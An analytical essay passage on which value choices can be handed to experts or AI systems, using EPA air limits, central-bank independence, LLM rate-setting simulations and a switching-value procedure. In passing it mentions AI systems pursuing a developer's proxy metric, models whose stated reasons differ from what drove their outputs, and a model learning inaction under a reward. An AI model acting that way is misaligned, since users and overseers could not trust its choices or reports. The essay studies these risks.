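In 2020 the EPA's outside scientific advisers disagreed about the annual limit on fine particles. Some wanted to keep it at 12 micrograms per cubic meter because the evidence linking particles to deaths was still too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that had found such links in places where the air was already cleaner than that. The Administrator sided with the first group. He stressed the studies' limitations and noted that the average concentration across them was 13.5, above the existing limit.

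President Biden's EPA reopened the question and added newer studies. This time the advisers all agreed that 12 was too high. A majority recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority thought 10 to 11 would be enough. The new Administrator chose 9, the middle of the majority's range.

The evidence changed between the two decisions, so they don't only reflect the values of two administrations. But the studies didn't determine the choice of 9. Suppose scientists agreed on the probability that particles still cause early deaths at each level (these figures are invented).

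| Annual limit | Probability that particles still cause early deaths |
|---|---|
| 12 | 95% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 9 | 45% |
| 8 | 25% |

An Administrator who lowers the limit until the probability of harm is below 50 percent will choose 9. One who stops once it is below 80 percent will choose 10, and one who wants it below 30 percent will choose 8. All three accept the same science and could claim to have left an adequate margin of safety. The advisers' ranges probably contained judgements of this kind too, since the EPA had asked them both what the studies had found and which limit would protect the public.

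The Clean Air Act handles this fairly sensibly, by making expert advice a default that an accountable official can override in public. It leaves the decision to the Administrator's "judgment", but an Administrator who departs from the advisers in any important respect has to explain why.

Industry groups and a number of states sued over the 2024 limit. In November 2025, under another new Administrator, the EPA stopped defending the limit and asked the court to strike it down, agreeing with the industry groups that the agency had exceeded its authority and wrongly ignored costs. Earlier that year it had said it would write a replacement rule, but now it called any such plan "irrelevant". On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected both the lawsuits and the EPA's request. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, points out that striking down the limit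 would have spared the agency the formal process for repealing a rule, which requires it to take comments and give reasons.

As of July 2026, the limit was still 9. Its effect depends on enforcement, and a group of states and local governments has sued the EPA for not formally listing the areas that exceed it. The EPA can also change the limit again. Lawyers at Bracewell (2026) think the ruling makes this easier because the court allowed the agency to reopen a limit early without the full review that the law requires every five years.

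### Science as cover

Wendy Wagner's *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) argues that agencies often engage in a "science charade", exaggerating how much science contributed to a limit so that they don't have to answer for the policy choices in it. For example, an Administrator who admits choosing a limit of 9 out of caution invites critics to ask why caution should win. Claiming that the science requires 9 moves the argument to the studies, where judges are reluctant to interfere.

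She divides the work of setting a limit into two steps. An agency first turns a phrase like "unreasonable risk" into a number, such as one extra cancer per million people, usually as an open policy choice. It then has to find the concentration that produces that risk, which often takes more than science, though it looks purely scientific. For formaldehyde and dioxin, agencies have to assume what low doses do to people, and few outsiders can tell which parts of the result rest on evidence and which on assumptions.

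Deference from judges is one of several incentives Wagner lists for agencies to present policy choices as science. Technical language also discourages the public from taking part and makes it harder for interest groups to object. Many officials may not notice that they are doing this, and Wagner distinguishes the unintentional charade from the deliberate kind.

She partly blames the charade for how little these laws achieved. By 1987, agencies had issued fewer than 15 percent of the limits she thinks necessary under the laws that told them to base limits on science. Congress increasingly told them to require whatever the best available technology could achieve instead, which produced about three times as many limits over the same length of time. The slow pace doesn't prove there was a charade, because honest scientists can also spend years arguing over weak evidence. She is more convincing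 on why agencies would disguise policy as science than on how often they do it.

An agency can also make the opposite mistake and call a question policy when evidence could answer it, which spares the agency an argument about the evidence. James Conrad, a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, raised this problem in his reply to Wagner, *The Reverse Science Charade* (2003). Chemical companies have an interest in treating disputes as scientific, because scientific uncertainty can delay a rule. But agencies can still make this mistake, and so can an AI system that has been told to hand back questions of value.

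Wagner would require agencies to separate the science from the policy in each rule and have judges check whether they have done so accurately. Judges would need to know whether a number such as 9 came from a study or from an official's choice, which may itself take an expert witness, but not whether the number is right.

### If judges deferred to AI

By April 2026 federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. If judges deferred to AI systems on technical questions, as they now defer to agency scientists, officials would have the same reason they have now to present a policy choice as a technical result.

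AI agents might strengthen the incentive to present policy choices as science. An official who wants a particular limit today has to get it past staff scientists, who may object or resign. With AI agents, the official could rerun the analysis with different instructions until it gave the desired answer, as the experiments with the immigration data suggest. This would be easier if courts deferred to the agency without requiring disclosure. If the agency had to publish the model version, the data and the instructions, opponents could rerun the analysis with a different assumption about low doses, for example, which they can't do with a scientist's reasoning from 2024. That could make the charade easier to catch.

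Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, is optimistic about AI in government but warns of "values laundering", in which a value choice made through an AI system appears neutral. He sorts agency decisions by how great this risk is. AI could do a great deal in routine cases, such as whether an applicant meets the criteria for a disability benefit, and could help organise the evidence for technical rules. Where reasonable people disagree about values, he would have AI set out the tradeoffs and leave the choice to democratic institutions.

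The same decision can fit more than one of his categories. He lists air-quality standards and drug approvals as technical rules, but he also calls the balance between drug safety and patients' access to drugs a value-laden tradeoff, and every drug approval involves that tradeoff. The categories overlap, so an agency that wanted less scrutiny would call its decision technical.

His suggestion for Congress avoids some of this difficulty because no one has to classify the whole decision. An AI system could use a rule's supporting documents to show legislators which assumptions the result depends on, such as the discount rate or the value placed on a life saved, and how the result would change under different assumptions. For the fine-particle limit, it could show which level would follow from each degree of caution.

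### Can an audit check a weight?

Under Caputo's main proposal, "deference to audit", judges would not have to understand an AI system to review an agency decision that relied on it. The agency would have to keep a file on the system, the Model and System Dossier, covering what the system does, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to break it, every later change and which official is responsible. If the agency kept the file, met set standards and had both independently confirmed, judges would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by showing a specific flaw.

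This improves on the rule in Baltimore Gas, because an agency would earn deference by testing its predictions instead of by being expert. It works best where an auditor has correct answers to compare with the system's. But accuracy can hide a value choice. In an invented example, two systems each decide the same 1,000 disability claims, and 500 of the claimants are eligible.

| | System A | System B |
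|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 20 | 80 |
| Ineligible people approved | 80 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 900 | 900 |
| Total approved | 560 | 440 |

Both systems are 90 percent accurate. System A is better if refusing a disabled person is worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify, and System B is better if the reverse is true. An auditor can count both kinds of error, but the counts don't show which is worse. The Dossier would help, because Caputo wants agencies to explain in it how they decided which error rates to tolerate. The judge would then have to ask whether Congress, or an official with the authority to do so, had made that choice, which a certificate of accuracy wouldn't show.

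Caputo's rule for updates is more useful here. Suppose the agency replaces System A with System B. Accuracy stays the same, but approvals fall from 56 to 44 percent, and 60 more eligible people in every 1,000 claimants lose their benefit. Under his proposal, a change this large would count as a "material model change", so the agency would have to announce and explain it rather than treat it as maintenance. If an update in effect rewrites the rule the system applies, he would also require the normal process for amending a rule, including public comment.

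The fine-particle limit would be harder to audit. An auditor could compare a model's predictions of hospital admissions with later records, but could not use records to check whether a limit of 9 or 10 micrograms per cubic meter leaves an adequate margin of safety. If the model recommended 9 and judges presumed that reasonable because its predictions had passed the audit, they would be deferring to a degree of caution that nobody had checked. They could instead limit the presumption to outputs that an auditor can score and require the Administrator to give reasons for the others.

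Even the scores can contain value judgements, as with the liver slides. A benefits system graded against past decisions would score well by copying harsh examiners. Caputo recognises that past decisions can be biased and therefore wants agencies to document their data.

It also matters who does the auditing. He suggests units inside each agency, the agencies' inspectors general, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Government Accountability Office. The last belongs to Congress, but the others are in the executive branch, where Slaughter has strengthened the president's control over officials. An auditor the president can fire may still report honestly that a model is 90 percent accurate, but is less likely to report that the administration has hidden a cut in benefits in it.

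Caputo accepts that if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, his proposal will only add more paperwork. Changing one number, the fine-particle limit, already took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

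## Independent central banks

A government that gives its central bank an inflation target picks the number itself and lets the bank decide how to reach it. This is the best-known attempt to have politicians set a goal and experts choose the means, so it is a good precedent for the proposal to leave value questions to people. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, requires an adequate margin of safety but leaves an official to choose the number.

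A central bank's main tool is a short-term interest rate. When it raises the rate, borrowing costs more and people spend less. Prices then rise more slowly, but some workers lose their jobs. Most of these effects take a year or more, so the bank has to act on forecasts.

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer (1994) distinguished goal independence, which lets a bank choose its own goals, from instrument independence, which lets it choose how to reach them. They thought a central bank should have only instrument independence, because the public can hold it to account if elected politicians set its goals.

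The Bank of England comes close to this. The government sets the inflation target, now 2 percent, and the Bank has set the interest rate since 1997. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Governor has to write the finance minister a public letter explaining why. The Federal Reserve has more say over its goals. Congress told it to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but didn't define or rank them. The Fed chose its own 2 percent target in 2012, and it decides how to balance inflation against jobs.

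### The weight that remains

Even a precise inflation target doesn't determine how much unemployment to accept in order to reach it. Economists often represent this choice with a loss function, a formula that scores how bad an outcome is:

L = (inflation gap)² + λ(employment gap)²

The inflation gap is the distance between inflation and its target, in percentage points. The employment gap is the distance between unemployment and the lowest rate the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. The weight λ (lambda) is how much the employment gap counts relative to the inflation gap.

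Suppose a central bank is choosing between two paths for interest rates. Path A keeps rates high and ends with an inflation gap of 0.5 and an employment gap of 3. Path B cuts rates sooner and ends with an inflation gap of 2 and an employment gap of 1.

| λ | Loss on path A | Loss on path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.25 | A |
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 4.5 | B |
| 1 | 9.25 | 5 | B |

Path A is better if 0.25 + 9λ is less than 4 + λ, or when λ is below about 0.47. Two members of a rate-setting committee could agree on every forecast and still vote for different paths, much as economists who agree about the climate can disagree about the discount rate.

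Evidence does affect the switching value. Nobody can observe the lowest sustainable rate of unemployment directly. If it is one percentage point higher than the bank thought, the employment gaps are 2 and 0 instead of 3 and 1, and path A is better for any λ below about 0.94. A committee member who wants path A could therefore argue for it by raising the estimate of that rate, without mentioning λ.

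Data cannot determine λ. Some economists derive it from models of what households want, and often get a small value. But the standard models assume that households share the losses of a recession, while in a real recession some people lose their whole wage and most lose nothing. The formula also treats unusually low unemployment as a loss, which many workers would dispute.

Debelle and Fischer argued that the government shouldn't leave this tradeoff to the central bank, but governments mostly have. The British government ranks price stability above growth and jobs, but after a shock it lets the Bank decide how quickly to bring inflation back to 2 percent. A bank that moves slowly is in effect using a higher λ.

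### Does independence lower inflation?

The main argument for independence is that a central bank that doesn't face elections can make a more believable promise of low inflation than a government can. Suppose a government promises low inflation but wants a boom before the next election. Firms and unions expect it to cut interest rates, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets more inflation without more jobs. An independent central bank can achieve lower, steadier inflation without sacrificing long-run growth, according to *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015), a post on the economics blog Money and Banking.

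Much of the early evidence came from comparing rich countries. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and grew about as fast as the others. This doesn't show that independence caused the low inflation, because countries whose voters or banks hate inflation might be more likely to create independent central banks, and might have kept prices stable without them.

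Debelle and Fischer found that countries with more independent central banks tended to lose more output for each percentage point by which they reduced inflation. If independence made a bank's promises more credible, firms should stop raising prices sooner and the loss should be smaller. The finding suggests that reducing inflation hurts the economy even when the central bank is trusted, but it doesn't show that independence is a mistake.

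Richard Nixon's tapes record him pressing the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to ease policy before the 1972 election, and the Fed did so. In a 2025 study, Thomas Drechsel found that political pressure on the Fed has had persistent effects on inflation.

By 2017 Summers himself had doubts. He told Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, that the argument about promises loses its force when inflation is too low. He also thought that central banks had moved closer to matters that elected politicians usually decide, such as who gets credit. Tucker includes the exchange in slides for his book, *Unelected Power* (2018), and replies that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low rates anger savers, who tend to vote, and because nobody would have trusted politicians not to inflate away the government's debts. The problem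 that Summers thought had faded came back in 2022, when inflation in the United States passed 9 percent.

### Who gains and who loses

Interest rates also move money between people. If rates rise by one percentage point, someone with a variable-rate mortgage of £200,000 pays about £2,000 more a year, and someone with £50,000 in savings earns about £500 more. A worker laid off because spending has fallen loses far more than either amount.

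Asset purchases, also called quantitative easing, have more visible effects on wealth. A central bank creates money and buys bonds with it, which lowers long-term interest rates and tends to raise the prices of shares and houses. If those prices rise by 10 percent, a household with £500,000 of shares and property gains £50,000, while a household that owns neither gains nothing. In 2012 the Bank of England reported that the richest 5 percent of British households held 40 percent of household financial assets outside pension funds. It also argued that most people would have been worse off without the purchases, because more of them would have lost their jobs.

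Both claims can be true, and together they make it hard to call asset purchases purely technical. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, 2022) makes the same point about unelected bodies in general, that their decisions involve policy choices and affect who gets what. The usual defence is that these effects are incidental to an aim the legislature chose, and that elected politicians can offset them through taxes. But politicians may not do so, and a central bank that waited for them to act would miss its target.

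### Tucker's conditions applied to an AI system

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the conditions that Tucker's book sets for giving power to officials whom voters can't remove. He argues that expertise isn't enough, because experts can advise in public while an elected official decides. There must also be a commitment problem, where politicians would be tempted to break a promise that the public needs them to keep.

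A minister can use an AI system's forecasts without letting it make the decision, so forecasting better than anyone else, the most common reason for letting a system decide, isn't sufficient. A system might help a government keep its commitments because it doesn't stand for re-election, but only if the minister can't change its instructions the week before an election.

Suppose a city wants to let an AI system set road tolls, and the council has promised to keep traffic moving at 30 kilometres an hour. The city has a commitment problem, which is one of Tucker's conditions, because councillors will want to cut tolls before elections. Four of his other conditions are harder to meet.

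Legislators should set a clear goal that outsiders can monitor, and rank the goals if there are several. Average speed meets this standard because anyone with a sensor can check it. If the council adds "and keep the city pleasant", the system has to decide how much speed to give up for quiet streets, which is the λ problem again.

**No major distributive choices.** Tucker would leave major distributive choices to elected politicians, as almost every country does with taxes. Tolls take a larger share of a cleaner's wages than of a lawyer's, and the cleaner may be unable to travel later. The council could set discounts for people on low incomes before it hands the tolls over to the system. Tucker writes in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that "What counts as politics can be determined only through politics itself," so the council also has to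 decide whether the remaining unfairness counts as major, and shouldn't leave that to the system.

**Public reasons.** An independent agency should publish the principles that guide its discretion and release enough data for others to check its forecasts. He also wants a committee in which each member has one vote, partly because the votes show the public where experts disagree. The toll system could publish its rules and every price it sets. Its written explanations would be weaker evidence, since a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the price.

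Legislators should be able to take the power back by amending or repealing the arrangement. They may also keep a power to overrule the agency in particular cases, if they use it openly. Debelle and Fischer describe a model in which the government can overrule the central bank but incurs a penalty for doing so. The bank then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones, because the government would otherwise step in after a large one. The council could give itself a similar power that it can use only by public vote. It would also need to keep some traffic planners, because without them the city couldn't run the tolls if it stopped using the system.

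Tucker's rule for emergencies may be his most useful one for AI. Before an agency does something that is legal but that legislators never contemplated, it should try to consult elected representatives. A toll system that found it could empty the roads during a storm by charging £200 would have to try to consult them first. But Baltensperger (2019), reviewing the book, says the boundary of the mandate in a crisis is difficult to set because systematic policy and flexibility conflict.

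### The Federal Reserve in court

A government can also change a central bank's policy by replacing the people who interpret its goal, even if the goal stays the same. Congress tried to prevent this by giving the Fed's governors 14-year terms and letting a president remove them only for cause, meaning neglect of duty or malfeasance, as WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) explains.

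In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud. She denies them and calls them a pretext for removing her over her votes on interest rates. On 29 June 2026, the day it decided Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Trump hadn't given her the procedural protections the law requires, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). Without them, he reasoned, protection from removal would amount to "little more than at-will employment".

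The ruling protects the Fed for now, but the justices didn't decide whether the allegations are true and sent that question back to the lower courts. Trump promised "appropriate action" against Cook the same day. AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that Kevin Warsh has replaced Jerome Powell as chair and that Powell has stayed on as a governor. The Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation of Powell over the cost of building renovations, then dropped it after a Republican senator threatened to block the nomination of his successor.

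The Court's reason for treating the Fed differently from other agencies is mostly historical. In a May 2025 order, described in Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court upholds for now Trump's firing of two independent agency officials* (2025), it had already called the Fed "uniquely structured" and linked it to the national banks of the early republic. Tucker's reason would be that a president who controls interest rates is tempted to break promises about inflation. That reason would be easier to extend to a new kind of body, such as one that oversees AI.

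### Language models as rate-setters

The journalist Leika Kihara reported that few central banks may be ready to let AI agents set policy, although more of them now use AI in their operations. Researchers have let AI agents set policy in simulations.

The most detailed of these, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), simulated the Federal Open Market Committee, the 12 people who set the Fed's interest rate. Each agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had a profile based on a real member. The agents received the economic data available at the time, discussed it and voted. Over 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulated rate missed the real one by 0.083 percentage points on average, compared with 0.126 for a forecast of no change. At the 74 meetings where the Fed changed the rate, the errors were 0.128 for the simulation and 0.37 for the no-change forecast.

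The simulation was about as accurate on the 22 meetings after GPT-4o's training data ended as on the earlier ones, and it did worst on famous decisions that the model remembered. This suggests that memory doesn't explain the results, even though GPT-4o could recall the outcome of almost every meeting when asked directly. The simulation has a weaker record when forecasting decisions that have not yet been made. In April 2026 an earlier version predicted a cut that month and a rise in June, and the Fed did neither. A corrected version got both right, but only in hindsight. Similarly, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatMacro* that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked competitive for past periods, but its forecasts of the actual future were mostly inaccurate and out of date.

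Another simulation, *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), was 93.75 percent accurate on meetings in 2023 and 2024, which would be 15 of the 16 scheduled. These scores measure how well a system imitates the Fed. A system that predicted the Fed perfectly would use the committee's λ and repeat its mistakes, such as keeping rates near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already above 7 percent.

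Kazinnik and Sinclair also changed the committee's membership. They gave three committees the same data from an invented period of rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, the kind of situation in which λ matters most.

| Committee | Change in the interest rate by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Four members replaced by past members who favoured lower rates | −1.24 points |
| Actual members | −0.66 points |
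| Four members replaced by past members who favoured higher rates | +0.43 points |

By contrast, telling the committee to care only about inflation raised the rate by about 0.06 points per meeting during the inflation of 2021 and 2022. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that appointments matter far more than the written mandate. The comparison overstates the difference, because the table adds up four meetings, and because high inflation and low unemployment were both reasons to raise rates in 2022, so the mandate had little to change. Still, the result fits Tucker's argument that personnel is not policy when the objective is specific enough, since the Fed's objective isn't that specific.

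Political pressure had a smaller effect. When a president secretly got the chair to propose a rate one point lower, the other members voted it down and the outcome didn't change. When the president made the demand in public, the members' own views moved by about a tenth of a point. If someone tampers with the instructions of a single AI system, there are no other members to outvote it. A committee of AI agents might help, but only if their views differ enough. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) gave language models more than 2,000 expert personas and found that their economic forecasts clustered much more tightly than those of human experts.

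Other researchers train a system to choose rates rather than predict them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Hinterlang and Taenzer, who trained one on a model of the American economy between 1987 and 2007. Its rule cut the central bank's loss by more than 35 percent compared with standard formulas and with the rates the Fed actually set. It also kept inflation and output steadier than a standard formula in eleven other economic models. But the researchers had to specify the bank's preferences in the reward, so the 35 percent measures how well the system met those preferences, which may have differed from the Fed's.

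The training setup can add further value choices. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) place a language model in six simulated economies and score it with a weighted sum of squared gaps, much like the loss function above. They warn that the model may learn to do nothing, because the penalty for acting comes immediately while the benefits take several quarters. The length of time the score covers therefore affects how much weight later unemployment gets.

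A model given no λ still tends to favour one side of the trade-off. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to evaluate economic policies with different outcomes. Most strongly preferred high growth, low unemployment and low inequality to low inflation and low public debt. Asked to choose between the two interest-rate paths without further instructions, such a model would probably favour path B. This tendency may also be unstable. Thomas Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that models usually split money equally in simple games, but that rewording the prompt reliably made their choices more selfish. A central bank that used a model would do better to have its committee choose λ, or to ask the model for the switching value and have the committee vote on whether λ should be above or below it.

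### Where the comparison breaks down

A central bank is unusually easy to hold to a goal. Government statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can see whether the Bank of England has hit its 2 percent target. Some AI systems could have a similar target, as the toll system does. But no single number would show whether a general assistant that drafts contracts, plans holidays and advises on medicines had served people well. If its developer invented one, the assistant might pursue that number even when doing so served people badly.

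Central banks also have few instruments. Parliament can understand what it means to let a committee set one interest rate, but an AI agent with a web browser, an email account and a credit card can act in more ways than anyone can list in advance. Central banks' experience since 2008 is a warning for AI, because objections to them grew as they added asset purchases and new powers over commercial banks. Money and Banking, which supports the Fed's independence, says the threats to the Fed's legitimacy grew sharply with its emergency lending and new tools, and recommends clearer limits on both.

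Finally, the members of a rate-setting committee are individually accountable. The Fed and the Bank of England publish how each person voted, and legislators can summon the chair or governor and ask why. Tucker counts on reputation to keep officials to their mandate, since a central banker who lets inflation run away will be remembered for it. An AI system has no career to protect, and its developer may replace it within months. In the toll example, the council could name an official who approves the system's rules and answers for the results. But that official would be responsible for thousands of prices a day, while the Fed's committee usually meets eight times a year.

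## What the cases share, and rules for drawing the line

In all ten cases, people or AI systems made choices that the facts didn't settle. The cases differ in how much those choices mattered, who made them and whether anyone else could object.

| Case | Where the value choice enters | How far it moves the result | Who makes it now | Can the people affected see and contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
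| Dioxin | How to classify doubtful slides, and what to assume about low doses | The low-dose assumption moves the limit about a hundredfold | Pathologists, toxicologists and regulators | Only with expert help |
| Hateful posts | What "hateful" means | Average scores for the same sentences ran from 0.51 to 0.94 | Platforms and AI developers | If the platform publishes its definition |
| Data analysis | Which question to ask, and which analysis to report | The estimated effect can change sign | Whoever runs or commissions the analysis | If the report includes the other analyses |
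| Safety limits | How much risk to tolerate | Suggestions to the FDA differed by a factor of 5,000 | Regulators, and developers for frontier AI | If the regulator gives its reasons, as HSE did |
| Climate economics | How much later generations count | $100 of damage in a century is worth $25 or $1.20 today | Governments, with economists' advice | People alive today can, but future people can't |
| Statins | How many people to treat to prevent one heart attack or stroke | The threshold is a 5 percent risk in the US and 10 percent in England | Guideline panels | Patients can refuse, but some never hear of the option |
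| AI agents | How to weigh price, time, emissions and privacy | Models differed from one another on 27 of 30 everyday tasks | The agent, unless the user steps in | Only if the agent reports its choices |
| Political facts | Which measures, caveats and words to use | The fact stays the same, but trust in it may change | AI developers | Readers see the wording, but not what the system left out |
| Air-quality limits | How much caution is adequate | Advisers' suggestions ran from 8 to 11 micrograms | The EPA's Administrator | Yes, through public comments and lawsuits |
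| Interest rates | How much jobs count against inflation | Simulated committees ended up 1.67 points apart | The rate-setting committee | Votes are public, but the weight isn't |

Climate economics is one of the easier cases to hand back to people, because much of the disagreement comes down to one adjustable number, the discount rate. Anyone can change it and see how the carbon price changes. A booking agent makes dozens of small choices that no single number controls, so its user has little to adjust. The liver slides are difficult for a different reason, which is that each doubtful slide hardly matters, but together they produce a count that regulators use.

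The choices that move a result furthest aren't always the easiest to notice, as the low-dose assumption for dioxin shows.

The last column matters because the people who bear the consequences often have the least chance to object. *Relative Principals* gives the example of predictive policing, where a model learns from biased arrest records and the communities most affected have the least opportunity to get it corrected. The paper argues that people should ask whether any AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides.

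### Simple rules

The most obvious rule, which gives AI questions about medicine and engineering and leaves ethics and politics to people, misclassifies some questions. It works for choosing the right antibiotic for a feverish patient. But it would also let AI set the threshold for prescribing statins, a medical recommendation that depends on a value judgement. And it would leave the cause of global warming to people because the subject is political in the United States, even though the question is factual and has a clear answer.

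Another rule sorts sentences instead of subjects, letting the AI say what is the case but leaving people to say what ought to be. In an answer about climate change, the AI could say "humans caused the warming" but not "governments should cut emissions." But the rule would also let it say "this beef contains no residue," even though that statement depends on the FDA's choice of a tolerable cancer risk.

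People could instead fix the goals and delegate the means, as the British government does when it gives the Bank of England an inflation target. This leaves the Bank to weigh jobs against inflation, but the main goal is clear and public. The rule works much less well for the conference trip. Nobody disputes the goal of being in Amsterdam by nine on Tuesday, but everything else the traveller might care about, from sleep to emissions, depends on the means.

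An AI system can also give conditional answers, such as the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide at each of several discount rates. A council buying buses needs answers like these, but they are less useful to a company moderating posts, because it must either leave each post up or take it down.

The last rule is to delegate whatever an auditor can check. An engineer can test whether a relief valve fails more than once in 1,000 uses, so there is little reason to ask the public about it. Caputo's deference to audit would extend similar trust to AI systems in government. But an audit can count a system's mistakes without showing which kind is worse, as with the two equally accurate benefits systems.

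### The honest broker and the map of policy paths

Giving conditional answers is the most promising of these rules for advice, because readers can see the disputed weight and change it. Researchers who study how experts should advise governments have developed the idea further.

*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., describes four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to use them, while a science arbiter answers the factual questions that officials ask. An issue advocate argues for one option. An honest broker sets out a range of options and what experts know about each, so that people can choose by their own values. If a city asked how many injuries a lower speed limit would prevent, an arbiter would estimate the number. A broker would also describe speed cameras and raised crossings, which the city hadn't asked about.

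Pielke thinks arbiters are enough when people share an aim and the facts are fairly clear, as when a tornado is coming and everyone wants to survive. When values conflict or the facts are uncertain, experts who claim only to report the science can end up arguing for a policy without admitting it.

An AI system might be a good broker, since it can describe twenty options almost as easily as two. But few people can compare twenty, so the system has to shorten the list, and the options it leaves out can steer the choice. Pielke expected a group of experts with different views to do this better than one person, which is a reason not to have a single model draw up the list for every city.

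Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who helped lead the climate panel's work on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch propose a more demanding model in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). They argue that people can't judge a goal well until they know what reaching it involves, so politicians can't choose a goal first and then have experts find the means. Experts should instead map several whole policy paths, each with its goal, means, costs and side effects. People compare the paths and may then change the goal. For example, meeting a strict limit on warming might take so much land for energy crops that food prices rise. Someone who had supported the limit might then accept a looser one, or prefer that everyone use less energy.

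The model fits the conference trip well, since the traveller may only find out what she cares about when she sees the three options side by side. But a map can take a lot of work to make, and it shows only the paths that somebody chose to include. The climate panel's assessments take years and hundreds of authors. AI systems could reduce that work, though people would still have to check the maps. Many decisions come out the same whichever values people apply, so drawing a map for every decision would be wasteful.

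### The switching-value procedure

An AI system can look for those decisions in five steps.

1. Work out what each option would do, and identify the weight that people dispute.
2. Calculate the switching value, the weight at which the recommended option changes.
3. Find the range of weights that people actually hold.
4. If the switching value is outside that range, recommend the option that wins throughout it. If it is inside, return the choice to the people responsible, together with the switching value.
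5. Repeat the calculation with high and low estimates of any uncertain facts.

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to a single person. Their rule lets an agent act if one option suits every preference the user might have.

Suppose a city is considering a 30 km/h limit on two roads (the figures are invented). On a street next to a school, the lower limit would delay 1,500 drivers by half a minute a day on 240 days a year, or 3,000 hours a year, and prevent one serious injury every two years. On a ring road, it would delay 10,000 drivers by two minutes a day over the same 240 days, or 80,000 hours a year, and prevent two serious injuries a year. The disputed weight is how many hours of delay people should put up with to prevent one serious injury. Dividing the hours by the injuries gives switching values of 6,000 hours per injury for the school street and 40,000 for the ring road.

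| Road | Hours of delay a year | Serious injuries prevented a year | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|
| School street | 3,000 | 0.5 | 6,000 hours per injury |
| Ring road | 80,000 | 2 | 40,000 hours per injury |

In a survey, residents valued preventing one serious injury at 10,000 to 60,000 hours of delay. All of them would accept the delay on the school street, so the AI can recommend the lower limit there. The ring road's switching value falls inside the range, so the AI should return that decision to the council. The AI could explain that the lower limit is worth having if preventing one serious injury is worth more than 40,000 hours of delay, or about eight hours a year for each driver.

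The AI should also check the injury estimate. If the limit would prevent only one injury a year on the ring road, the switching value rises to 80,000 hours, and nobody in the survey would want the limit. With better crash data, the council might therefore not need to have the argument.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why the AI should do this separately for each decision. It proves that if it is rational for someone to let an agent make every possible decision, they must come to agree with the agent's preferences on learning what it believes and wants. Suppose a council would accept 35,000 hours of delay to prevent an injury and its AI system would accept 45,000. They disagree about the ring road but agree about almost every other road, including the school street, so the council can safely delegate the school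 street even though the system's values differ from its own.

Herrmann and colleagues compare this to hiring a financial adviser who charges more than the client would like. Their proof assumes that both sides have consistent preferences, which they accept real AI systems may lack. They also point out that a more capable agent may face different decisions from those its principal would have faced. A council that had checked its system on speed limits would therefore have to check it again before letting it redesign junctions.

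The procedure's main weakness is that someone has to choose the range. If the city had surveyed only drivers, it might have found answers from 5,000 to 30,000 hours. Both results would then reverse, and the AI itself would reject the lower limit on the ring road and send the school street to the council. Trimming extreme answers has a similar effect, and it may exclude the parents whose children cross the road.

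The range of weights people hold can also be morally wrong. A survey of voters in a slave-holding society might have found hardly anyone whose weights favoured abolition. Some people refuse to give a weight because they think a city has no right to trade injuries against minutes, much as several philosophers refused to put numbers on discounting. The AI should report those refusals, since leaving them out would make residents look more willing to make the trade than they are.

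A city can reduce these problems by publishing the range and letting anyone ask to widen it. It is usually better to start with a wide range. If the range is too wide, the council spends time on decisions it could have delegated, but if it is too narrow, the AI settles questions that people would have answered differently, and they may never find out.

### What developers tell their models

AI developers have written their own rules for contested questions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes factual questions, matters of taste and moral questions (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should give the answer with the strongest scientific support. If a user likes anchovy ice cream, the model can chat about it. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally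 describe the laws, customs and different views without taking a side.

OpenAI makes exceptions for some value questions. Its models should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and they should answer plainly when there is no "valid opposing perspective". These are still value questions, so OpenAI has answered them itself. That seems reasonable and close to the switching-value procedure, since almost nobody today holds values that would permit slavery, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which opposing perspectives are valid.

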